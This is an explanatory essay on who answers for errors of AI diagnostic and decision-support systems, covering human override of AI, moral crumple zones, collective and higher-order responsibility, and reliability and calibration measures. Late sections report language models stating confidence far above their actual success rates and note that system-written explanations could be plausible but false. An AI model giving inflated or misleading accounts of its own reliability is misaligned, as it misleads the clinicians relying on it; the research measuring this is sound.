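A rough calculation shows how hard it would be for this physician to improve on the system. If her errors and the system's are independent, then in 100 cases she would be right and the system wrong about 8 times, while the system would be right and she would be wrong about 48 times. She would add nothing if she never overrode the system, and she would lose 48 correct diagnoses to gain 8 if she always followed her own view. To improve on the system, she would have to be more than six times as likely to override it when only she is right as when only the system is right. The assumption of independence probably makes her task look easier than it is, because cases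 the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for her too.

The calculation treats the physician and the system as alternatives and leaves out what she might learn from reviewing the system's answer. Reviewing an answer can be easier than finding one. Specialists might do better than generalists. A doctor at the bedside may also notice a problem with the system's information, such as a wrong entry in the patient's history.

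Matthias thought that human supervision fails when the machine has more information than its supervisor, and that if an expert could control every diagnostic machine, nobody would need the machine. He overstated the second point, because a system can also help an expert. But a generalist cannot guarantee diagnoses she could not have made herself, even if her hospital asks her to. It would be fairer to make her answerable for things she can check, such as whether the system had the right patient's test results.

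### The moral crumple zone

People may blame a supervisor for a failure even if she had little chance of preventing it. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest to the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored persistent trouble with the plant's filters and designers had not given the operators the information they needed.

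In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, which gave them little practice at flying by hand. Airbus also knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

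Elish acknowledges that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but she objects that responsibility stayed with them after much of the control had moved elsewhere. A rule that the clinician always has the final say could have the same effect if the clinician has to approve dozens of results an hour. The rule is less worrying when a doctor has time to think and can order another test. The radiologist who could have recommended a biopsy had more control than the pilots did in their last minutes.

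Operators do not always take the blame. The press attributed the Therac-25 overdoses to a computer error, partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish worked from a few famous accidents, so her study cannot show how common moral crumple zones are. According to an essay on AIhub, people who serve as moral crumple zones also do the routine work of correcting a system's errors, and the system gets the credit. If a hospital records only the final diagnoses, its figures could make a system look more reliable than it is.

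### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove mathematically that accountability breaks down when AI systems become autonomous enough. They model people and AI systems acting together, and divide the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. A legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: anyone with a share made a causal difference to the outcome.
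- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability that he or she could have assigned to the outcome when acting.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches some minimum size.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if people and AI systems are part of the same feedback loop. For example, a diagnostic model might inform a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose response changes what the diagnostic model does next.

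It also requires a high level of autonomy, which Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that a system's action falls outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent the system's beliefs are of the supervisor's. *A* is the lowest product for any AI system in such a loop.

In the model, there are some outcomes that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − *A* and that nobody outside it can causally affect. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares of responsibility can therefore total at most *n*(1 − *A*). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. With three members, the threshold is two-thirds, so if *A* is 0.7, the shares can total no more than 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility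 falls to nobody. This contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

Ordinary decision support usually falls outside the theorem. If a person reviews a system's recommendation with no feedback during the decision, there is no loop, so the theorem does not apply however autonomous the system is. Where there is a loop, autonomy is likely to be too low for the theorem to apply. If every action falls within what the doctor would approve, executive autonomy is zero and so is the product. Tibebu and Shemtaga's clinical example has a loop of three, and its lowest product is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667.

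How much executive autonomy the system has depends partly on what counts as an action. If the action is the treatment, the doctor's veto keeps the system's executive autonomy at zero. If it is the recommendation, a system that often suggests diagnoses the doctor would hardly consider has some executive autonomy, even though she can reject them. But the threshold for a loop of one doctor and one system is 0.5, so more than half of the recommendations would have to be ones she would hardly consider. That is conceivable for very hard cases, but unlikely in routine use.

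A system below the threshold can still leave a gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a legitimate division always exists there, but their proof assumes that the probabilities the parties could have assigned to the outcome add up to at least 1. Low autonomy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a doctor, a hospital and a developer could each have given a rare error a probability of only 0.1. The axioms then allow them a total share of 0.3, even if there is no loop and the system has no autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 groups, but this doesn't settle the matter because the simulations apply the model's own formulas and, as they acknowledge, test only its internal consistency.

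Two of the axioms are also open to doubt. Someone who knowingly and needlessly exposes a patient to a 10% risk of death may be entirely to blame if the patient dies, but the foreseeability axiom would limit his share of responsibility to a tenth. The completeness axiom treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided, but courts sometimes hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm, a doctrine that Tibebu and Shemtaga cite.

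The theorem therefore adds little to the case against relying on one accountable person in decision support. That case rests mainly on what a clinician or manager can know and check. The theorem's axioms also let any number of people hold shares, so it is not really about single individuals. Tibebu and Shemtaga find that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

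## Sharing accountability across teams and institutions

If no single person can answer for everything that went wrong in the radiologist's case, several people or organisations might do so together. Writers use "collective accountability" in three senses, each of which gives the patient's family someone different to turn to. Several individuals may each hold a share of the accountability, an organisation may be accountable in its own right, or everyone who takes part in a practice may have a common duty to improve it.

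### Shares, group agents and common duties

When accountability is divided into shares, the radiologist answers for deferring to the system, the manager for buying it, and the engineer for testing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) calls this "shared" responsibility and reserves "collective" for cases where blame does not attach to separate individuals. Giubilini and Levy (2018) argue in *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* that most of what philosophers have called collective responsibility is really individual responsibility, and that responsibility is genuinely collective only where individuals act jointly.

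*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) defends the stronger view that an organised group can be an agent over and above its members, with beliefs and goals that it acts on. One such group is the company that operated the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, yet the law held no individual responsible to an extent that matched the harm. List argues that others can fittingly hold a group agent responsible if it can make moral judgements about its choices and be guided by them, has access to the relevant information, and controls what it does. A hospital, unlike a crowd of pedestrians caught in a stampede, plausibly meets these conditions, since its committees weigh safety against cost, receive reports of errors and can withdraw a product.

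List warns that we can't conclude groups are responsible just because holding them responsible would fill some undesirable responsibility gaps. A gap might just be an unfortunate fact. Someone who wants to hold a group accountable has to show that the group is an agent, which limits how far group responsibility applies to decision support. The hospital and the developer each qualify, but the two of them plus a regulator do not, because they have no common goals and no way of making decisions together. The family can hold the hospital or the developer accountable, but not the whole supply chain as one body.

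List (2021), in *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, suggests that machines might one day qualify as responsible agents, as companies already do. He proposes that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or there is an arrangement to transfer liability for them. Today's diagnostic systems do not function as moral agents, so they would need such an arrangement.

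The third meaning comes from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who wrote about sweatshops. She thought that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system shares a duty to change it, even if they broke no rule. This includes shoppers, manufacturers and the exploited workers themselves, who know the conditions best. How much each must do depends on their position and power. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies this to AI and combines it with the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that people share a duty to uncover common problems and settle them by argument. Buddeberg's concerns include the low-paid workers who label training data and whether doctors will still allow themselves to decide against a system's findings.

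Buddeberg accepts that this kind of responsibility has no fixed institution to answer to, because any member of the community may ask for reasons. In Bovens's terms, every member is a forum, but no particular member can impose consequences, so it is a poor remedy for a family with a complaint. It is better suited to choices that precede any single error and that no developer or radiologist has the standing to make alone, such as how many missed cancers a society will accept in exchange for fewer needless biopsies.

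### Four gaps and who takes them

Lang and colleagues propose "shared responsibilization", a scheme for medicine that draws on both individuals and organisations. To responsibilize is to accept a responsibility that ordinary moral principles do not assign to you. The term comes from John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), which applies it to choices in which every option has a moral cost. Lang and colleagues extend it to choices like the radiologist's, which is difficult because he cannot know which option is right.

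Lang and colleagues start from the principle that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. Doctors normally have duties to prevent mistakes, explain a diagnosis, answer for harm and keep it from happening again. When a black box contributes to the diagnosis, it becomes unclear whether anyone can fulfil these duties, so Lang and colleagues identify a gap for each. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to the radiologist's patient.

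| Gap | What somebody ought to do | Who takes it | In the radiologist's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee when and for whom the system will err, and prevent the harm | Developer | Look for types of tumour that the system misreads, and warn hospitals |
| Explanatory | Explain how the system reached its result | Hospital and its staff | Tell the patient that the system and the radiologist disagreed, and why he deferred |
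| Retrospective accountability | Answer for the harm afterwards | Hospital and its staff | The radiologist apologises and the hospital helps with the family's losses |
| Corrective | Stop the error from recurring | Developer | Study the missed tumour, then retrain and retest the system |

Lang and colleagues assign responsibility for each gap to the group whose ordinary work is closest to it. Developers already fix defects, and clinicians already obtain consent and admit mistakes. The authors also intend this division to encourage good character in each group. Developers who refuse their part may grow careless about the people their product affects, and clinicians may end up approving its recommendations without scrutiny if they refuse theirs.

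The corrective duty covers past harm as well as future risk. In 2012 a New York hospital wrongly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who died of sepsis soon afterwards. The hospital then changed its discharge policy and required extra checklists. Lang and colleagues see these changes both as protection for later patients and as something the hospital owed to the boy and his family.

However, if nobody can say why the system classified the tumour as benign, a hospital that accepts responsibility for the explanatory gap still cannot explain the classification. As Buddeberg points out, a person who stands between a black box and those it affects can at best explain the intentions behind its use or how others used it. The hospital therefore takes on a substitute duty to tell the patient what it does know, including that the two readings conflicted. This duty is useful because a patient who knew of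 the conflict could have asked for the biopsy herself.

The scheme also separates tasks that depend on each other. A developer cannot learn from a missed tumour unless the hospital reports it. If radiologists skip the biopsy whenever the system's result is benign, the hospital discovers a missed cancer only when the patient falls ill. The hospital therefore needs to help correct errors too, for example by following up patients for whom a doctor and the system disagreed.

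### Why the blameless should take any of it

Lang and colleagues think that none of these parties is to blame for the part of the harm that falls in the gaps. They still ask the parties to accept responsibility for it, mainly because the parties chose the conditions under which the gaps arise. The developer built the system, and the hospital bought it, knowing that it would make errors nobody could explain. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act that culpably worsens one's own knowledge a "benighting act". Lang and colleagues argue that some benightedness is unavoidable here. A hospital chooses between using the system, which means losing insight into the basis of its diagnoses, and refusing it, which means keeping the errors and biases of human readers, although it does not choose any particular mistake.

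They describe accepting responsibility as "forced supererogation", a term from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. A supererogatory act goes beyond duty, and normally a person can decline it without doing wrong. In a forced case, the act is especially praiseworthy and omitting it is wrong, yet a person who omits it is not to blame.

This seems hard on the radiologist. If the system is accurate enough, he was arguably obliged to defer to it, and he must now bear a burden for having done so. Lang and colleagues reply that cases of forced supererogation are harsh by nature and that sharing the burden makes it smaller. In response to the worry that apologies invite lawsuits, they argue that doctors should expect fewer claims overall if the system reduces errors overall. But a doctor's apology could still be used against him in court, so a hospital that wants candour would probably have to protect him.

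For organisations, forced supererogation seems needlessly complicated as a justification. A hospital that knowingly accepted an error rate is accountable for that choice in the ordinary way. Before it scans the first patient, it can commit to explaining errors and compensating for them, and families should not have to rely on its generosity for either. The idea fits the radiologist better, since he may have had no say in the purchase.

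### Taking responsibility by saying so

Lang and colleagues also need to show how an apology from a blameless person can change who is responsible, and they borrow an answer from Kiener. A speaker can say "it was my fault" to report a fault, but also to take on a burden when nobody can tell whose fault it was. Similarly, saying "I promise" creates an obligation that did not exist before. But saying that one is at fault does not make it true, so the declaration can at most oblige the speaker to answer for the harm, without making her deserve blame.

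Kiener has since given the idea a different foundation. The strongest objection to it was that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now argues that the people involved are answerable before they declare anything. On this view, a person is "strictly" answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not careless. Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver treated the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents. He owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control.

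Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When someone fails to do what she has reason to do, that reason persists as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had a duty to guard against collisions, so after the collision the next best thing is to answer to those he harmed. The same reasoning supports the hospital's substitute duty when it cannot explain the system's result.

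The radiologist, the hospital and the developer all meet Kiener's test, since each contributed to the late diagnosis and had a duty to guard against missed cancers. Each is also answerable for the whole death, because the others' involvement is no excuse. Kiener adopts the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's point that someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. This conflicts with Tibebu and Shemtaga's axiom that the shares must add up to 1. Kiener's view is more plausible for a duty to explain, since the developer's duty does not reduce the radiologist's.

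Many people now qualify, since testers, interface designers and safety consultants may all have contributed. Kiener concedes that it is impractical to hold everyone answerable and unfair to pick out a few arbitrarily. This gives declarations a new purpose, because someone who steps forward permits others to hold her answerable, and singling her out is then no longer unfair.

That works only if someone steps forward, and a company facing a large claim has good reason not to. A hospital can do better by appointing someone in advance to answer to patients, with the authority to obtain records from everyone else involved. Questioning this person first would not be arbitrary, because she accepted the role. Her appointment would not release anyone else from accountability.

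### Doubts about whether the idea fits

Isaac Taylor doubts that existing philosophical models of collective responsibility will help much with AI. He thinks they either do not apply to the use of AI in high-stakes decisions or identify a kind of responsibility too weak to remove the problems caused by a responsibility gap.

Both problems could arise in the radiologist's case. If collective responsibility requires joint action, a developer and a hospital that merely have a contract may not qualify, because they need not be pursuing a common project. Young's model applies, but a general duty to reform healthcare gives the family neither an apology nor compensation. Taylor's objection is weaker against Lang and colleagues' scheme, in which identified parties are asked to accept specific tasks, because the scheme doesn't depend on finding a group that is already responsible. Whether it removes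 the harms of a gap depends on whether those parties accept the tasks.

Wood (2024) replies to Taylor that, despite the hype about "autonomous" weapons, one or more people will almost always be ultimately and obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them and for everything that follows. This useful corrective partly applies to medicine, since somebody at the hospital approved the purchase and can explain what evidence of accuracy the hospital had at the time. But armies have a chain of command, whereas a medical AI system passes between organisations that do not command each other. It would also be too much to hold the hospital official who signed the contract responsible for everything that follows, because the developer may change the software two years later, or a radiologist may stop looking at the scans himself.

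People early in the chain of responsibility may not see themselves as part of it. Lang and colleagues assign two of their four gaps to modellers, data scientists and their companies, but many medical systems begin as university research. *Publication on Responsibility in Healthcare AI* (Willem, Buyx and Müller, 2025) examines how researchers think about responsibility as their work moves from the laboratory to practice. It calls the result "suspended responsibility" and describes trouble with including researchers in shared-responsibility models. Timing is a plausible cause. Researchers have no patient to answer to while a model is a prototype, and by the time a hospital uses it, they may have moved to another project and lost access to the data. A scheme that relies on researchers needs to state when their duty begins and who takes it over when they leave.

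All of this adds to the worry that when accountability is shared, nobody is held accountable. Each party can point to another or assume that another will act. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces the problem to institutions, arguing that responsibility diffuses when many people shape a system without clear lines of accountability between them. If that is right, the way people combine their decisions should affect who can be held responsible. Several mathematical results concern this relationship.

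### A panel that votes

Suppose a three-member hospital panel must decide whether to adopt a diagnostic system. Its rule is to adopt the system if it is accurate enough and staff have time to check its results. The members vote separately on each condition.

| Member | Accurate enough? | Time to check? | Member's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Adopt |
| Bo | Yes | No | Reject |
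| Cleo | No | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Reject |

Both conditions pass by two votes to one, so the hospital adopts the system even though two of the three members think it should not. With three conditions, as in Da Silva's committee, a decision can pass even if every member opposes it.

Suppose staff have no time to check the results, and a patient dies. Bo can say that he predicted this, and Cleo that she thought the system too inaccurate to use at all. The philosopher Philip Pettit has used votes of this kind to argue that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are premature.

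In a later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if she is a competent agent, her action helped cause that feature, and she could have done something less likely to contribute to it. By these conditions, all three panel members are responsible for the adoption. Accuracy would not have passed without Bo's "yes", and he could have voted "no". The same is true of Cleo's "yes" on time.

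But Bo believed the system was accurate. To escape responsibility, he would have had to vote against his honest judgement. Braham and van Hees set such worries aside by assuming that every available alternative is reasonable. If it is unreasonable to expect members to vote dishonestly, none of the three is responsible for the adoption, not even Ana, who favoured it.

If every alternative counts as reasonable, the panel is also an example of what Braham and van Hees call fragmentation, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Bo is responsible for the finding that the system was accurate enough but not for the finding that staff had time, and the reverse is true of Cleo. In Braham and van Hees's example, a hiring committee is split equally between three candidates, and the chair's casting vote goes to Ben, who specialises in social choice theory. Only the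 chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome. A member who voted for Alice, another specialist in that field, shares responsibility for the choice of field but not for the appointment of a man.

Braham and van Hees prove that, in a large class of situations, a procedure can rule out both fragmentation and gaps, which they call voids, only if it has a dictator. A dictator, in their sense, is someone who can bring about any possible outcome whatever the others do.

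Shared accountability is still possible despite this result. Under the theorem, any feature of an outcome can be relevant, however trivial, and only individuals' actions count. Formal roles fall outside it, so a hospital can still make the panel's chair answer for the whole decision, or answer for it as an organisation. The theorem does show that a panel cannot decide as equals, leave no gaps and have every responsible member answer for exactly the same things. Lang and colleagues accept that accountability will be fragmented and try to plan how it is divided. The family may then receive four partial answers and have to piece them together, which is another reason for the hospital to appoint one person to collect them.

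### Who decides last

Most clinical decisions happen in sequence. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) study procedures in which each participant acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones did. Their test of responsibility is stricter than Braham and van Hees's. A participant is responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have prevented it no matter what later participants did. They call it a responsibility gap when nobody meets this test, and "diffusion" when more than one person does. They count diffusion as a defect because it lets people blame each other or wait for someone else to act.

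Clemency for American prisoners on death row shows that a responsibility gap can remain even when people decide in sequence. In many states, both a board and the governor must support a petition. If the board refuses first, the governor cannot grant clemency. But the board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused. If the prisoner later proves to have been innocent, neither is responsible under a test that requires the power to guarantee a different outcome. That verdict is hard to accept. Braham and van Hees's weaker condition avoids it because the board could have made the execution less likely.

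The example is still relevant to any hospital that requires two approvals. Suppose a biopsy goes ahead only if a radiologist and a second reader both approve it. If the radiologist refuses and the patient has cancer, there is a gap of the same kind. Now suppose either of them can order the biopsy alone. If neither does, both could have prevented the missed cancer, so there is diffusion instead of a gap. But the gap moves to needless biopsies. If the radiologist orders one, the second reader cannot stop it, and the radiologist could not have been sure of preventing it, because the second reader might have ordered it anyway. A hospital that is more concerned about missed cancers than needless biopsies therefore has a reason to prefer the second rule.

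Jiang and Naumov cite an earlier result by Naumov and Tao on avoiding both gaps in procedures where everyone knows all the earlier moves. Such a procedure is free of gaps if and only if, however events unfold, there is some stage at which one participant can force the decision either way, though it need not always be the same participant. For example, a hospital could let the radiologist decide alone when he agrees with the system, and send disagreements to a second reader who then decides alone. Every patient would have an identifiable decision-maker without one person deciding every case.

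These results consider what people had the power to do but not what they knew. The second reader could have ordered the biopsy, so she counts as responsible, even if no evidence available to her suggested cancer. A procedure that is free of gaps in Jiang and Naumov's sense would therefore give the family someone to question, but there may still be nobody who deserves blame for the death.

Jiang and Naumov also find that checking a procedure for gaps is "Π₃-complete" and checking it for diffusion is "Π₂-complete". This means that no method can check every large procedure quickly for either defect unless P = NP, which most experts believe is false. Checking that a procedure has neither defect is Π₂-complete, which puts it in a lower complexity class than checking for gaps alone. This should not be a problem for a single department, because ten people making yes-or-no decisions produce only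 1,024 combinations, which a computer can go through at once. Forty people produce about a trillion, so complexity could matter for a procedure that runs through many organisations.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

When nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for the lack of a responsible party, which *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls second-order responsibility. If a conference assigns a paper to a reviewer who never reads it, the reviewer is responsible for the missing review. If the chair never assigns the paper, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair is responsible for there being nobody to hold accountable.

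The idea also fixes the problem with the rule that requires two approvals. The radiologist who refused the biopsy could not have guaranteed it, but by approving it, he could have guaranteed that the patient would either get the biopsy or have a second reader who was responsible for refusing it. He is therefore second-order responsible for the missed cancer, and the verdict on the clemency board changes in the same way.

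Sometimes nobody is responsible even at the second order, so Jiang and Naumov define third and higher orders in the same way. They prove that if *n* participants each act once, in sequence, and the outcome is unacceptable, at least one of them is responsible at some order no higher than *n*. They prefer this approach to group responsibility because it often identifies one individual instead of spreading the blame. Higher-order responsibility applies naturally to managers. For example, a hospital director who introduces a diagnostic system without assigning anyone to investigate its errors may not have caused any particular misdiagnosis, but she is responsible for leaving nobody accountable if those errors aren't investigated.

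The proof assumes that each participant acts only once, but a developer may update a system many times in response to what hospitals report. It also does not require the participants to be human, so if a diagnostic system counts as one of the *n*, the responsible participant could be the software. In their paper on sequential decisions, Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for what artificial agents do should, at present, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. The proof does not determine which of the two is responsible, so the hospital and the developer would have to settle that before they put the system to use.

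## What a reliability figure does and does not tell a user

A hospital and a developer have to agree on how often a diagnostic system is wrong before they can divide accountability for it, and no single number is enough to establish that. Suppose a tool checks scans from 1,000 patients at Hospital A, 100 of whom have cancer. It flags 80 of the patients with cancer (true positives, or TP) and misses 20 (false negatives, FN). It also wrongly flags 90 healthy patients (false positives, FP) and correctly clears the other 810 (true negatives, TN). Hospital B then buys the same tool. It still misses 20% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, but only 20 in 1,000 of Hospital B's patients have cancer.

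| Measure | Formula | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 890/1,000 = 89% | 898/1,000 = 89.8% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80/100 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Accuracy is the least informative of these when the condition is rare. A tool that cleared every patient would be 90% accurate at Hospital A and 98% accurate at Hospital B, but would find no cancers. When the tool flags a patient, the doctor needs to know its precision. Nearly half of flagged patients have cancer at Hospital A, but only about one in seven do at Hospital B, because there are fewer cancers to find and more healthy people to flag by mistake. A developer could therefore mislead a hospital by honestly reporting the precision measured at another hospital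 where cancer is more common.

None of the four measures would have helped the radiologist who deferred to a benign result. The share of cleared patients who have cancer is more relevant to that decision. At Hospital A it is 20 out of 830, or 2.4%, although the risk is probably higher among those whose scans worried a radiologist.

### A figure for the tool and a probability for the patient

All these measures describe a batch of cases. If a doctor knew only that the tool had flagged her patient, its precision of 47% would be a sensible estimate of the chance of cancer. But many tools compute a probability for each case and flag those above some threshold. One flagged scan might have a probability of 95% and another 52%, and the precision figure averages over both.

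A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions scored 80% turn out to be true. In general, P(true | score = *p*) = *p*. Nobody can check this on one patient, because she either has cancer or doesn't. A calibrated score also isn't necessarily useful. If 10% of patients at Hospital A have cancer, a tool that gave every patient there a 10% chance would be calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whom to biopsy. At Hospital B, where 2% of patients have cancer, the same score would be five times too high.

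Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, conflate the two kinds of figure. They argue that systems should communicate their reliability, and discuss the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which gives child-welfare staff a risk score of up to 20 when they are deciding whether to investigate a report of maltreatment. They propose a second score for the tool's reliability, for example contrasting 80% confidence that a case scores 18 with 20% confidence. But they describe the F1 score as "also known as 'model confidence'" and treat it as a measure of the system's confidence in a prediction.

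An F1 score is a single number for the whole tool, calculated from a set of test cases whose correct answers are known. At Hospital A, the score would be 0.59 for every patient, including those the tool got wrong. A screener who saw the same F1 score beside every family's risk score could not use it to decide which risk scores to doubt.

The proposal still mostly works if a probability for each case replaces F1. Dorsch and Deroy mention that logistic regression, the statistical method behind the AFST, produces probability estimates with its output. In the main experiment they cite in support, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also displayed a probability for each prediction. In *John Dorsch*, a report on a talk by Dorsch, Peleška and Krutský (2025) object that a confidence value for each prediction is often not feasible because most evaluation metrics are global. Accuracy and F1 are global, but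 many models already compute a number for each case. Calibrating that number is harder than producing it.

The AFST raises a further problem because its risk score already expresses an estimated likelihood that child-welfare services will be involved with the family later. A probability of that outcome would largely repeat the score. A useful second score would have to show something else, such as how much the first would vary if a few records were missing or the developers had used slightly different training data. Screeners might value this, since Dorsch and Deroy cite interviews in which users found the tool unreliable because its score seemed to change at random when they ran it again. A screener would learn from a range such as "between 13 and 18" that the score can vary, but might not learn this from "80% confident".

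### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists who study how well people judge their own performance distinguish two things that people tend to conflate when they talk about "confidence". Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to tell which of your answers are right and which are wrong. Metacognitive bias is a general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough. A student who expects 90% on every exam and always gets 60% is biased. If she is more confident about the questions she gets right than about those she gets wrong, she also has some sensitivity.

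An AI system can combine strong bias with useful sensitivity. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model gave a probability for each one and then tried to solve them. The researchers excluded 13 unsuitable problems. For the remaining 87, the model's stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, an average that implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only 9 (10.3%).

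The model's probabilities still helped to rank the problems. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and only 5 of the other 70.

The design probably exaggerated the bias, because the model kept only problems that it rated highly, and these would have included many that it had overrated. Nine successes are also too few to measure sensitivity precisely. But the result shows why the distinction between bias and sensitivity matters in practice. With enough past results, someone else can correct a bias by replacing each stated probability with the success rate that usually goes with it, but no such replacement can create sensitivity.

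### Reasons, counterfactuals and confidence

A probability does not include reasons that a user could challenge. In *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, Dorsch and Moll (2024) propose that systems provide reasons for a recommendation, counterfactuals that show how it would change if the facts were different, and a level of confidence.

Dorsch and Moll imagine two hikers at a crossroads, one who knows the mountains and one who knows only how to use navigation technology. If they disagree about the path, the hiker who knows the mountains will want to hear why her partner prefers the other route, what would change his mind, and how sure he is. Dorsch and Moll compare a decision support system to this partner, but call it a "quasi-partner" because it contributes expertise without being able to bear a real partner's social responsibility.

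Suppose a system recommends investigating a family because of a parent's recent drug charge. It might report 90% confidence and add that this would fall to 40% without the charge. A screener who knows that the charge belongs to someone else with the same name can then discount the recommendation. If the system had reported only the 90% figure, she would not have known that her information was relevant.

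Dorsch and Moll say that the confidence figure could be the system's precision, recall or accuracy, and in a note they stay neutral between global figures and probabilities for single cases. But in their counterfactuals, removing a drug charge from one family's file lowers the figure from 90% to 40%. Only a probability for that case could fall this way, because the removal does not change the tool's recall on thousands of other files.

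Counterfactuals have limits too. Learning that a loan applicant with an income of $50,000 would have been approved with $60,000 tells a user roughly where the model's cutoff is, but not whether that cutoff is right. Peleška and Krutský add that someone has to decide which changes are small enough to count as "nearby". They also want a fidelity condition requiring explanations to reflect how the model actually reached its result.

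That condition seems essential, because Dorsch and Moll judge explanations largely by whether they make users see the system as trustworthy. A plausible but false explanation could do well on that test. Dorsch and Moll avoid the problem by assuming that the machine cannot lie or intentionally mislead. That assumption is safe for logistic regression but less safe for systems that write their own explanations. They also accept that their approach works only where there are reliable confidence scores.

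### Confidence in words

A language model will give a confidence figure for any answer if a user asks for one. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues against taking this figure at face value, because it is just more generated text, and a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do.

Some older models' confidence ratings were almost useless. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of the Chinese nursing licence exam, asked four models to rate their confidence in 237 answers each. GPT-4o gave a high rating to 165 of its 166 correct answers, but also to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Small models, which are cheaper to run, have the same problem. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90%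 of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

A model also computes a probability for each word or symbol it might produce next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it chooses can serve as a measure of confidence. Researchers often compare such measures by the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested these internal probabilities and the models' stated confidence on 2,487 questions from US medical exams. The internal probabilities had better Brier scores for every model, ranging from 0.09 to 0.35, compared with 0.10 to 0.42 for stated confidence. For GPT-4o, the best model, the difference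 was only 0.01. Many commercial products do not show users the internal probabilities, so doctors can often see only the stated confidence.

Later models do better on average, but unevenly. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, put 2,000 medical exam questions to each of six models. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

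ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |share right − average confidence|

Google's Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, at 90.4%, but ranked fifth for calibration, with an error of 0.094. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate, at 88.6%, but had the lowest calibration error, at 0.060. Calibration varied even more across medical specialties. The average error across models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A hospital that saw only the pooled figure would not know which department should be more careful. The researchers did not control for how hard the questions were, so the specialty itself may not be the cause.

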